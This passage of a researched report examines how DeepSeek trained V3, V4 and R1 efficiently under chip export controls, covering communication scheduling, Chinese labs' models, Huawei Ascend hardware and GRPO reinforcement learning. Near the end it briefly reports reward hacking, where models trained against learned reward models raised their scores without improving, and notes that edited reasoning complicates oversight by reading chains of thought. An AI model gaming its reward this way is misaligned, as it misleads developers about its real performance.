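This covers only the outward trip on the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions. The results also have to be sent back, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, involves similar traffic. Epoch AI concludes that communication alone could easily have taken longer than the whole 55-day run.

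DualPipe, DeepSeek's scheduling method, overlaps much of this time with calculation. It cuts the work into small batches and pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another. While one batch's tokens are travelling to their experts, the chips calculate for the other batch. DualPipe also feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends, which reduces the time chips at either end spend idle. Zhao and colleagues measured a training step at 19.9 seconds, including about 2 seconds of idle time of this kind.

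Hiding the traffic takes up to 20 of the H800's 132 processing units, which handle communication during training instead of calculating. Feeding from both ends also requires two copies of the model's parameters, although Wang and Kantarcioglu cite later work showing that this part of the method is unnecessary. DualPipe was new, but its way of splitting the backward pass came from researchers at Sea AI Lab in Singapore.

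DeepSeek also reduced traffic between servers by limiting each token to experts in at most four of them. When two of a token's experts are in the same server, the token needs to cross InfiniBand only once, and the chip that receives it can pass it on over the faster NVLink. The 256 experts were spread over eight servers, with 32 in each, so eight experts picked at random would be in about five different servers on average. V2 had a similar limit. The hardware therefore affected the model itself, because the router sometimes has to pass over an expert it would otherwise have chosen.

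Zhao and colleagues present both DualPipe and the limit on routing as ways of dealing with the H800, but most of the traffic these techniques save would have gone over InfiniBand, which the export rules had not slowed. The limit on routing works because NVLink is faster than InfiniBand, and it should work even better on an H100, where NVLink is nine times as fast, than on an H800, where it is about four times as fast. An American lab training V3's design on H100s would have wanted both techniques. It could also have used tensor parallelism, and would have had less reason to reduce traffic inside each server.

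Zhao and colleagues also say that the eight InfiniBand adapters in each of their servers compensate for the slower NVLink, but Nvidia's standard H100 servers have eight adapters of the same speed.

Some of DeepSeek's attempts to reduce communication between chips failed. It sends tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halves that part of the traffic, but the results come back in 16 bits because they need more precision. Its engineers invented another 8-bit format that was more accurate in tests on models of about 7 billion parameters, but they dropped it because encoding and decoding the numbers could add 50 to 100 percent to the communication work.

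The same paper contains a rare direct statement that policy limited DeepSeek's hardware. The company designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips at an estimated network cost of $4,390 per chip, compared with $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network. Zhao and colleagues say that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" DeepSeek installed just over two thousand chips. A simpler network can connect 2,048 chips at the same cost per chip, so DeepSeek got little of the saving it had designed for. Zhao and colleagues don't say which policies they mean, or whether DeepSeek ever intended to buy 16,384 chips for this cluster.

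The software does not make up for slow links when the model is in use, either. Zhao and colleagues calculate that transfers over InfiniBand limit V3 to about 67 tokens a second for each user, even if computation added no time. On Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system that connects 72 newer chips at 900 GB/s in each direction, the limit would be about 1,200. They have not tested either figure, but the difference gives an idea of how much speed a lab loses when it can't buy newer hardware.

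The techniques are also evidence about whether DeepSeek told the truth about its chips. *DeepSeek*, Gregory Allen's April 2025 testimony to a House science subcommittee, cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who argued that DeepSeek probably did use H800s because so many of its improvements suit slow links between chips. Allen agrees that DeepSeek must have many H800s and that a lab could train V3 on them alone. He adds that this doesn't rule out H100s elsewhere in the company, and mentions Chinese press reports that DeepSeek used H100s for R1.

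### How fast the chips ran

By the rule of thumb for training compute, each H800 averaged about 327 trillion operations per second over V3's training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists the chip's rated speed as 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. Its rated speed for 8-bit numbers is about twice that.

Zhao and colleagues measured 432 trillion when they counted every possible comparison between tokens. Half of those comparisons are unnecessary, because a token can only attend to earlier tokens, and leaving them out gives 385 trillion.

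| Way of counting | Operations per second, per chip | Share of 16-bit speed | Share of 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 327 trillion | 33% | 17% |
| Measured, necessary comparisons only | 385 trillion | 39% | 19% |
| Measured, all comparisons | 432 trillion | 44% | 22% |

The rule of thumb comes out lower partly because it leaves out the comparisons, giving 222 billion operations per token instead of DeepSeek's 250 billion. The GPU-hours also include some work after pre-training, which lowers the average further. With DeepSeek's count and only the 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training, the average is 386 trillion operations per second per GPU, almost exactly what its engineers measured. DeepSeek's numbers are therefore consistent with each other, which they might not be if someone had made up a low total.

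Epoch AI did a similar calculation and found the reported hours "if anything high" for a model of this design. It estimated that V3's training used 23 percent of the chips' peak 8-bit speed, but it assumed a slower version of the H800 than the one DeepSeek says it used. With the faster version, the share falls to about 17 percent, so most of the chips' 8-bit capacity went unused even with DeepSeek's work on communication.

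V3 took fewer GPU-hours to train than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B almost entirely because it has fewer active parameters. The programmer Simon Willison puts Llama's training text at about 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, each of Meta's H100s therefore averaged about 328 trillion operations per second, practically the same as DeepSeek's H800s. Meta had faster links and used 16-bit numbers, while DeepSeek's software and 8-bit arithmetic brought each of its chips up to Meta's pace but not beyond it. V3 has fewer active parameters because it is a mixture of experts, a design that the H800's slow links made harder to use.

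John Moolenaar (2026), chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote in a letter to the commerce secretary that Nvidia's records showed its staff helping DeepSeek achieve major gains in training efficiency. The letter quotes the records on an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and on the total of 2.788 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek had used the same words in its public description of V3, so Nvidia's employees may only have copied them. Nvidia may well have given DeepSeek technical support, as it does for many customers, but the letter doesn't identify any technique that came from Nvidia.

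### What 5.576 million dollars paid for

Of the 2.788 million GPU-hours behind DeepSeek's figure, 2.664 million went to pre-training, 119,000 to teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The figure includes this last stage, although Allen told Congress that it did not. At 2 dollars an hour, the stage adds only 10,000 dollars.

The rental price of 2 dollars per hour is a convention for estimating cost, since DeepSeek describes the cluster as its own. Denain and Wu use 1.50 to 3 dollars per hour for such chips, which would put the cost of the run between 4.2 and 8.4 million dollars.

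The figure leaves out much larger costs, including salaries, the cost of running the model for users, and the earlier experiments such as the 8-bit trials on smaller models.

Denain and Wu compared spending on final training runs with all spending on computing power for research and development at three companies, which gives an idea of how much experiments can add to the cost. Final runs accounted for about 10 percent of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 percent at its competitor MiniMax. If V3's run was a similar share of DeepSeek's spending on research computing, the total would be between about 25 and 58 million dollars. This is only a rough guide, because the shares cover all of a company's models over a year and the estimates for the two Chinese companies are uncertain.

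Buying hardware costs far more than renting it for two months. According to Allen, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times the cost of the V3 run. SemiAnalysis also says that the two companies share the chips and use them for trading, serving customers and research, so only part of that spending should be counted towards V3.

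Allen objects to comparing DeepSeek's figure with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American companies are said to spend on a model, because the American totals include costs that DeepSeek left out. The final run of Llama 3.1 405B is a closer comparison, and it would have cost about 62 million dollars at the same 2 dollars an hour.

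## Later models and other Chinese labs

A lab that cannot buy enough foreign chips can design models that need fewer operations or switch to chips made in China. A lab might cut operations just to save money, but a switch to Chinese chips is harder to explain without the controls, because those chips are slower and their software is less developed. DeepSeek's later models and those of Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent and Ant mainly cut operations. Huawei switched to Chinese chips, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are now trying to do both.

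### Sparse attention in DeepSeek-V3.2

DeepSeek-V3's latent attention shrank the stored record of earlier tokens, but the model still compared each new token with all of them, so the number of comparisons grew with the square of the text's length. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes sparse attention, which avoids most of this work. A small component, the indexer, quickly scores every earlier token, and the model runs its full attention calculation on only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a 128K-token text, the longest the model accepts, that is one token in 64.

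The indexer still has to process every earlier token. It uses little computation because it has few heads and works with 8-bit numbers, but *IndexCache* (2026) points out that every layer has its own indexer and that their combined computation becomes significant in long texts.

DeepSeek added sparse attention to an existing version of V3 by training it further. It first trained the indexer alone to predict which tokens full attention would weight most heavily, and then trained the whole model on 944 billion tokens, about 6 percent as many as it used to pre-train V3. DeepSeek thus used extra compute in training to make the model cheaper to run. The new model scored about as well as the old one, and four points higher on an independent test of long texts.

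DeepSeek says it made the change because ordinary attention requires too much computation on long texts, both for serving users and for training after pre-training.

The saving is smaller per answer than per token. On programming contest problems, V3.2 wrote about 42,000 tokens per answer, while Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote 22,000 and got a better rating. By DeepSeek's own account, efficiency had also not made up for having less compute. The paper attributes V3.2's narrower knowledge of the world to "fewer total training FLOPs", and DeepSeek planned to fix this with more pre-training.

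### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two sizes, Pro and Flash. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of attention layer, which alternate through most of the model. One kind merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry and then, in Pro, attends only to the 1,024 most relevant entries. The other merges those of every 128 tokens and attends to all the resulting entries. In a million-token text, the first kind selects from 250,000 entries and the second attends to about 7,800. Both also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

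At that length, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as many operations per token as V3.2 and 10 percent as much cache. V4-Flash needs 10 percent as many operations and 7 percent as much cache. In short texts, attention takes up little of the computation, so making it more efficient saves little. V4-Pro probably needs about a third more operations per token than V3.2 on these texts, because it has 49 billion active parameters instead of 37 billion.

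These savings apply to running the model. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3. V4-Flash is better evidence of more efficient training. It has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which took about three-quarters of V3's operations. Its base model still beat V3.2's on 17 of the 24 benchmarks that DeepSeek ran, though it did worse on some tests of mathematics and code. Some of the improvement must come from the training text, since V4-Flash was trained on more than twice as much as V3 and DeepSeek says the quality was better.

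V4 also dropped the rule that limited each token to experts in a few servers, one of the techniques DeepSeek had presented as a response to the H800. New software divides the experts into groups, or "waves", and starts calculating for one group while the tokens for the next are still travelling.

DeepSeek updated the smaller model in September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model in which most of the tokens in a prompt skip most of the work in the last 20 layers. This nearly halves the computation needed to process a prompt. Layers also share their selections of relevant tokens, which reduces the indexing work.

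DeepSeek has used these savings to serve more people. According to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*, customers of the model marketplace OpenRouter used V4.1-Flash for 59.2 trillion tokens in the second week of November, four times as many as two months earlier. On 16 November DeepSeek began limiting how much free users could do.

### Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent, Ant and Huawei

Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, is a mixture of experts much like V3, but with 384 routed experts in each layer instead of 256. It still uses eight per token, or one in 48. Moonshot chose this ratio by training smaller models, and reported that it took about 40 percent fewer operations than a ratio of one in eight to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. Moonshot also halved the number of attention heads, because the extra heads improved the model only slightly and greatly increased the computation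 needed for long texts. Moonshot trained K2 on H800s. K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about a tenth fewer operations than V3's.

Moonshot also helped spread Muon, an optimizer, which is the procedure that sets how much each parameter changes during training. Keller Jordan and colleagues in the United States introduced Muon in 2024. Moonshot adapted it for large models, and DeepSeek then used it for V4 because it made training faster and more stable. Neither Muon nor the reasons for using it had anything to do with restricted chips.

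MiniMax changed attention more radically in MiniMax-M1, from June 2025. Seven of every eight layers use linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a running summary of fixed size. MiniMax said that M1 needed a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's operations to write an answer of 100,000 tokens. It put the cost of M1's reinforcement learning at $534,700, for three weeks on 512 H800s. That figure is consistent with a rental price of about $2 per GPU-hour, but it leaves out the pre-training of the model that M1 was built on. A few months later MiniMax went back to ordinary attention in its next model, M2, explaining that linear attention had done worse on complicated reasoning. Computing power was no easier to get by then, so which savings a lab keeps does not depend on scarcity alone.

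Tencent had released Hunyuan-Large in November 2024, before DeepSeek-V3. The model has 389 billion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for each token. It mainly saves memory, by sharing keys and values within groups of attention heads and between neighbouring layers. Tencent calculates that this makes the key-value cache about 95 percent smaller than with standard multi-head attention.

Ant, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, gave a shortage of chips as a reason for its design. Its March 2025 paper on the Ling models described training a mixture of experts with 290 billion parameters without "premium GPUs". Ant estimated that training on a trillion tokens cost 6.35 million yuan on high-end chips and 5.08 million on lower-grade ones, a fifth less. The saving came from cheaper hardware and does not mean that the model needed fewer operations. The paper identified the chips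 only by letters.

Huawei's Pangu models show that a company can replace foreign chips without economising on computation. In 2025 Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 of its own Ascend chips. By the rule of thumb, that took 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Huawei then adopted the more efficient mixture-of-experts design for Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model that it trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips.

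### Signs of Blackwell chips in the newest models

The newest models from four of these companies may have been made with better American chips than the H800. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an analysis by Will DePue, looks for traces of a model's starting values from before training. Developers normally generate these values at random, and the results can depend on the chip used. DePue found that the traces in six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant match Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Those in earlier models from the same companies match Hopper, the generation that includes the H800, the H100 and the H20. He confirmed the match on actual Blackwell chips for V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026.

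This is strong evidence that the companies had access to Blackwell chips, but weaker evidence that they trained on them, since a lab could create the starting values on one machine and train on others. It also doesn't show whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented abroad. If the companies did train on Blackwells, then DeepSeek, at least, kept reducing the number of computing operations even after it had a better chip than the one that supposedly forced it to be efficient.

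| Model | Date | Chips | Saving claimed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Plus (Ant) | March 2025 | Several types, not named | A fifth of the cost of pre-training | Premium chips are scarce and expensive |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei) | May 2025 | About 6,000 Ascends | Few active parameters | Efficient training on Ascend |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | 512 H800s, for reinforcement learning | 75% fewer operations than R1 for very long answers | Cost of long reasoning |
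| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | H800s | About 40% fewer training operations than with one expert in eight | Better results for the same compute |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | H800s, for measuring running costs | Full attention to 2,048 tokens at most | Cost of long texts |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | Blackwell, according to Unemployment Labs | 90% fewer operations per token than V3.2 at a million tokens | Cost of long texts |

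Only Ant gives limited access to chips as a reason for seeking efficiency. The others may have had it in mind, but the reasons they give would apply equally to an American company. The most common saving is in the computation needed to run models on long texts, which fits the shift Jin and colleagues found in Chinese research after 2022 towards running trained models more efficiently.

### What changes on Huawei hardware

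Huawei's current chips have nearly the opposite strengths to the H800. *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026) gives the specifications of the Ascend 950DT, the version meant for training. It has 144 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, and its links to other chips run at 2,000 GB/s, five times as fast as the H800's. But it calculates more slowly than the H800. The related 950PR performs 1,784 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. Chips usually perform about half as many on 8-bit numbers, which would make the 950PR less than half as fast as an H800 at that precision.

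*DeepSeek-V4* contains a formula that shows what this means for a mixture of experts. Let h be the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, and d the width of an expert:

- processing a token in one expert takes 6 × h × d operations
- sending the token there and back takes 3 × h bytes, at one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back
- a chip can therefore do 2 × d operations for each byte it sends, which for V4-Pro is 6,144

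A chip has to wait for data if it calculates faster than its links allow at this ratio. If an H800 sent all this traffic over its 50 GB/s InfiniBand connection, the connection could support only 307 trillion operations per second, less than a sixth of the chip's rated 8-bit speed. The Ascend's links could support about 12,000 trillion, or half that if the quoted speed counts both directions. Either figure is far more than the chip can calculate. A lab using Ascends therefore has less need for DeepSeek's tricks for reducing communication and more need to reduce calculation.

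Links this fast connect only chips in the same "supernode", a group of machines wired together to act as one. Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and Huawei worked on a supernode of 128 Ascend 950s, sixteen times as many chips as an H800 server has.

Changing chips also means changing software. The small programs that run on a chip are called kernels, and those written with Nvidia's CUDA software do not run on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek now writes most of its kernels in TileLang, an open-source language that can be translated for chips from Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Huawei. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend support for TileLang and for its own libraries for attention, matrix multiplication and communication between experts (Shan and Patel, 2026, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*). Shan and Patel consider Huawei's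 software mature and expect DeepSeek to be using mainly Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. Expansión is more cautious, and stresses that the work has not displaced CUDA or made Ascend chips equal to Nvidia's.

Long training runs are the hardest test for slower chips. A lab using them needs more chips to finish in the same time, and a cluster with twice as many chips will fail about twice as often if each chip is equally reliable. Even with Nvidia hardware, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s.

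A training run can also go wrong when every chip works. During V4's training, the loss, which measures prediction error, repeatedly spiked, and restoring an earlier saved version helped only temporarily. DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the experts, and the router seemed to make these values worse. It capped the values and, whenever a spike occurred, temporarily used a slightly older copy of the model to choose the experts. Both methods worked, but DeepSeek does not fully understand why.

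On an unfamiliar chip, engineers must also work out whether such a jump comes from the model, a bug in a new kernel or faulty hardware. DeepSeek wrote its kernels to give bit-for-bit identical results each time they run on the same data, which makes the cause easier to find. Huawei reported that it trained Pangu Ultra without any such jumps, after adding steps that keep the values passing between layers in range. But the *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascends, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for training.

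A smaller project went better in 2026. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports the Shenzhen government's claim that a Huawei-led team adjusted all of V4-Pro's parameters on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, an earlier chip. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, notes that Chinese chips have done well at running models but that their makers still struggle with training. Post-training also takes far less computation than pre-training. Pre-training V4-Pro on 1,000 910Cs would take about 16 months at 30 percent of the chips' rated speed, the share Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE.

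### DeepSeek-V5 and Alibaba's own chips

DeepSeek's next flagship model, V5, would be a much bigger test. The *Wall Street Journal* article carried by the Hindustan Times cites people familiar with the matter as saying that DeepSeek has been training V5 on Ascends. Other reports describe only a plan to do so. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a report from the Chinese financial newspaper *STAR Market Daily*, which cited several industry sources. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, expects full training in 2027, while OhmyNews mentions industry talk that pre-training will start at the end of 2026. DeepSeek may have been running trials before the main training run, which would reconcile these accounts, but it has not confirmed any of them.

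TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026) reported in October that the name V5 had appeared in DeepSeek's public code. TMTPost's *DSH测试文件“泄密”，DeepSeek V5就要来了？* explains that the three V5 identifiers are in a test file and may be placeholders. They don't show which chips DeepSeek is using.

There is better evidence that DeepSeek runs finished models on Ascends. According to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*, DeepSeek has published the software it uses to serve V4.1-Flash to large numbers of users on Ascend 950s. DeepSeek says that a 128-chip system typically begins its answer within 0.3 seconds and then writes 138 tokens a second, for prompts averaging 98,000 tokens. Others can now test the software, though it covers only running models.

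DeepSeek is also paying for more computing power. OhmyNews reports that DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in June 2026, its first outside investment, and about 100 billion in October. The largest share will go to a data centre of its own that will draw about a gigawatt, and some will go to designing a chip for running its models.

Alibaba already designs chips through its subsidiary T-Head. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said on 19 November that the company was training the next generation of its Qwen models on them, but he did not disclose how many it was using or how well they performed. T-Head plans to start mass production of its Zhenwu V900 chip, with three times the performance of its predecessor, in early 2027. OhmyNews describes Alibaba as the largest Chinese applicant for American chips, so the company evidently does not expect its own chips to be enough soon. Alibaba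 is also making its models more efficient. Qwen4-Max, released the same week as Wu's statement, uses nearly half as many tokens as before for each attempt at a task, so the same chips can serve almost twice as many customers.

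## How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone

The savings described so far come from a model's design or the software that trains and runs it. With DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek changed how the model learned by applying pure reinforcement learning to V3's base model, V3-Base. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the settings, the cost and DeepSeek's reasons, only some of which concern saving compute.

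### From a question to a reward

V3-Base has not learned to answer users, so the training program puts each question into a short template. The template describes a conversation in which an assistant first thinks through a problem and then answers it, with tags marking the two parts. It gives no advice on how to think, because DeepSeek wanted to see what kind of reasoning would develop without guidance.

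At each training step, the model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the answers differ. DeepSeek capped each answer at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 after that.

A program then scores the answers by fixed rules. It tests code, and in mathematics it gives 1 if the answer in a marked box is right and 0 otherwise. Answers that put the reasoning inside the right tags earn a second reward, which counts as much as the first. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily tell whether a proof is correct.

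The science questions are multiple-choice with four to eight options, so a model that guesses at random will earn the reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek says the training went through the set of questions 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 different questions. In its paper, DeepSeek lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions for reinforcement learning and does not explain the difference. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of the models, describes the training data as coming from unknown sources.

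### How GRPO turns rewards into learning

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. It gives every answer an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. (If all 16 follow the required format, the format reward adds the same amount to each score and doesn't change the final values.) The mean is 4/16, or 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. A right answer gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, which is +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, which is −0.58.

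| Right answers out of 16 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.242 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

All the tokens in an answer get the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a right answer gets the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem. Training discourages detours only on average, because they also appear in wrong answers, where they get a negative advantage.

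When all 16 answers are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If a base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 has about a 15 percent chance of containing at least one right answer. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance is under 2 percent. This kind of reinforcement learning can therefore only get started on questions that the base model already solves sometimes.

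Two restraints kept the updates from changing the model too much. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and used them for 16 updates, so by the last update the model had changed since it wrote the answers. The program compared each token's new probability with its old one and stopped rewarding an increase beyond a set limit. It also applied a small penalty when the model drifted from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest model every 400 steps, which let the model eventually move far from V3-Base.

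### What DeepSeek saved, and its reasons

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm developers had commonly used for this stage, compares an answer's reward with a predicted reward instead of with the rewards of other answers. A second network, called a value model, makes the prediction while the answer is still unfinished. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the value model is typically as large as the model being trained. For R1-Zero, that would have meant storing and updating about 671 billion more parameters.

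A value model would also have been hard to train. Wang and Kantarcioglu point out that usually only the last token of an answer gets a reward, so the value model has little to learn from at earlier tokens. DeepSeek adds that a model that reasons at length often reverses what it wrote earlier, so a partial answer is a poor guide to the result.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, justifies the algorithm by saying that it needs far fewer training resources than PPO. *DeepSeek-R1* calls it more practical "especially when training large-scale models with constrained resources". This sentence fits the argument about scarcity well, but it does not mention export controls or specify the constraint.

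PPO could have trained the model to reason about as well as GRPO did. When DeepSeek compared the two on a model with 16 billion parameters, PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but came close to GRPO after engineers tuned one setting. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more answers per question than PPO, because GRPO scores each answer only against the others to the same question. DeepSeek therefore needed less memory and tuning with GRPO, but may have used more compute to generate text.

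DeepSeek could have saved a little more memory and computation by dropping the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which requires storing and running that copy. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the penalty is unnecessary when fixed rules decide the reward.

DeepSeek gives two reasons for using fixed rules instead of a learned reward model. A learned model would have needed retraining during the run, which takes compute and complicates the process. It is also open to reward hacking, in which the model being trained gets a high score without doing what the developers wanted. DeepSeek saw this happen later when it trained with a reward model for helpfulness, and the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. It had also tried a reward model that graded each step of the reasoning, but found that steps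 were hard to define and grade, and that the limited benefit didn't justify the extra computation.

DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns "may limit model exploration". People who write out solutions often omit the steps where they check their work or change their minds, so a model trained to copy those solutions gets few examples of either. The paper also says that relying on human-written reasoning makes training hard to scale up, which concerns the labour of writing it. DeepSeek does not present the choice as a way to save computing power.

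Some of V3's efficiency techniques, including multi-token prediction and DualPipe, helped with the reinforcement learning. The software also checked answers while other work was under way, and moved each model out of the chips' memory once its part of the loop was done.

### Results and cost

DeepSeek tracked the model's progress on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. The average score for a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem, the score was 86.7 percent. On the hardest category of MATH, another set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 percent.

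Memorised test questions probably do not explain these scores. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared ten words in a row with a test question, though it admits that this would miss paraphrased questions. Better evidence comes from the 2024 Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad (CNMO), which took place after V3-Base's training data ended. R1-Zero scored 88.1 percent on it, while the ordinary version of V3 scored 43.2 percent.

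The answers also grew longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared at first and became common only after training step 8,000. DeepSeek highlights an answer in which the model stopped partway through an equation, wrote that this was an "aha moment" and started again.

Liu and colleagues suggest that some of the extra length is a side effect of the algorithm. GRPO, as they write it, divides an answer's effect on training by the number of tokens in the answer. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is therefore penalized a tenth as much per token as one of 1,000, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When they removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and accuracy did not drop. The side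 effect cannot fully explain R1-Zero's longer answers, because its accuracy jumped along with its answer length when DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200.

Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, or 101,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to $202,000, or about 4 cents for each of the 5.3 million answers.

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
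| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $294,000 total for R1 excludes the cost of its base model, V3, and of earlier experiments, including trials on A100s with a model of about 30 billion parameters. Pre-training V3 took 26 times as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. Adding V3's $5.576 million brings the total to about $5.9 million.

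The reinforcement learning depended on that earlier spending. DeepSeek first tried the method on a model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 16 billion. Neither made meaningful progress on the AIME, and both started to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The method began to work well on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. A lab could not produce a reasoning model for the 294,000 dollars alone, because it would first need a base model good enough to learn from its own attempts.

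### Unreadable reasoning and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek attributes R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese to V3-Base's training text, which was mostly in those two languages. R1-Zero was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, and it scored 46.6 percent on a test of following detailed instructions, compared with 58.6 percent for V3-Base.

DeepSeek started again from V3-Base to make R1. It collected thousands of reasoning examples, starting from R1-Zero's answers. It kept the correct, readable ones, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more using these as a guide, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also had V3 translate the reasoning into the language of the question. It then trained V3-Base to imitate the finished examples before any further reinforcement learning.

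R1 often writes "I" in its reasoning, where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided the first person. DeepSeek describes the motive for this style as "primarily product-driven", since users prefer reasoning that reads like a person thinking aloud. It warns that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it reflects the company's engineering, not human-like intelligence. R1's reasoning is easier to follow than R1-Zero's partly because people and other models edited the examples it learned to imitate, which complicates efforts to supervise a model by reading its reasoning.

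Copying tidy examples was not enough to stop the languages from mixing, so DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward to R1's reinforcement learning. This reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the intended language. R1-Zero's rules would have given the same score to two correct answers to an English question, even if one chain of thought was entirely in English and the other had a fifth of its words in Chinese. The new reward adds 1.0 to the first score and 0.8 to the second, so GRPO favours the first.

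DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward on a small, 7-billion-parameter model. Consistency stayed stable during training with the reward but got steadily worse without it. The reward made little difference to results in mathematics and slightly worsened those in coding. DeepSeek kept it anyway because people prefer readable output.

DeepSeek then collected about 600,000 reasoning answers from the partly trained model, discarding wrong ones and those with mixed languages. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the model on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. It added learned reward models to the fixed rules only for the final 400 steps, because longer training on human preferences led to reward hacking. The finished R1 therefore learned a good deal by imitating text, much of it written by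 DeepSeek's own models.

DeepSeek published scores for the stages in between. R1-Dev1 is the model after it had copied the first few thousand examples.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1-Dev1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
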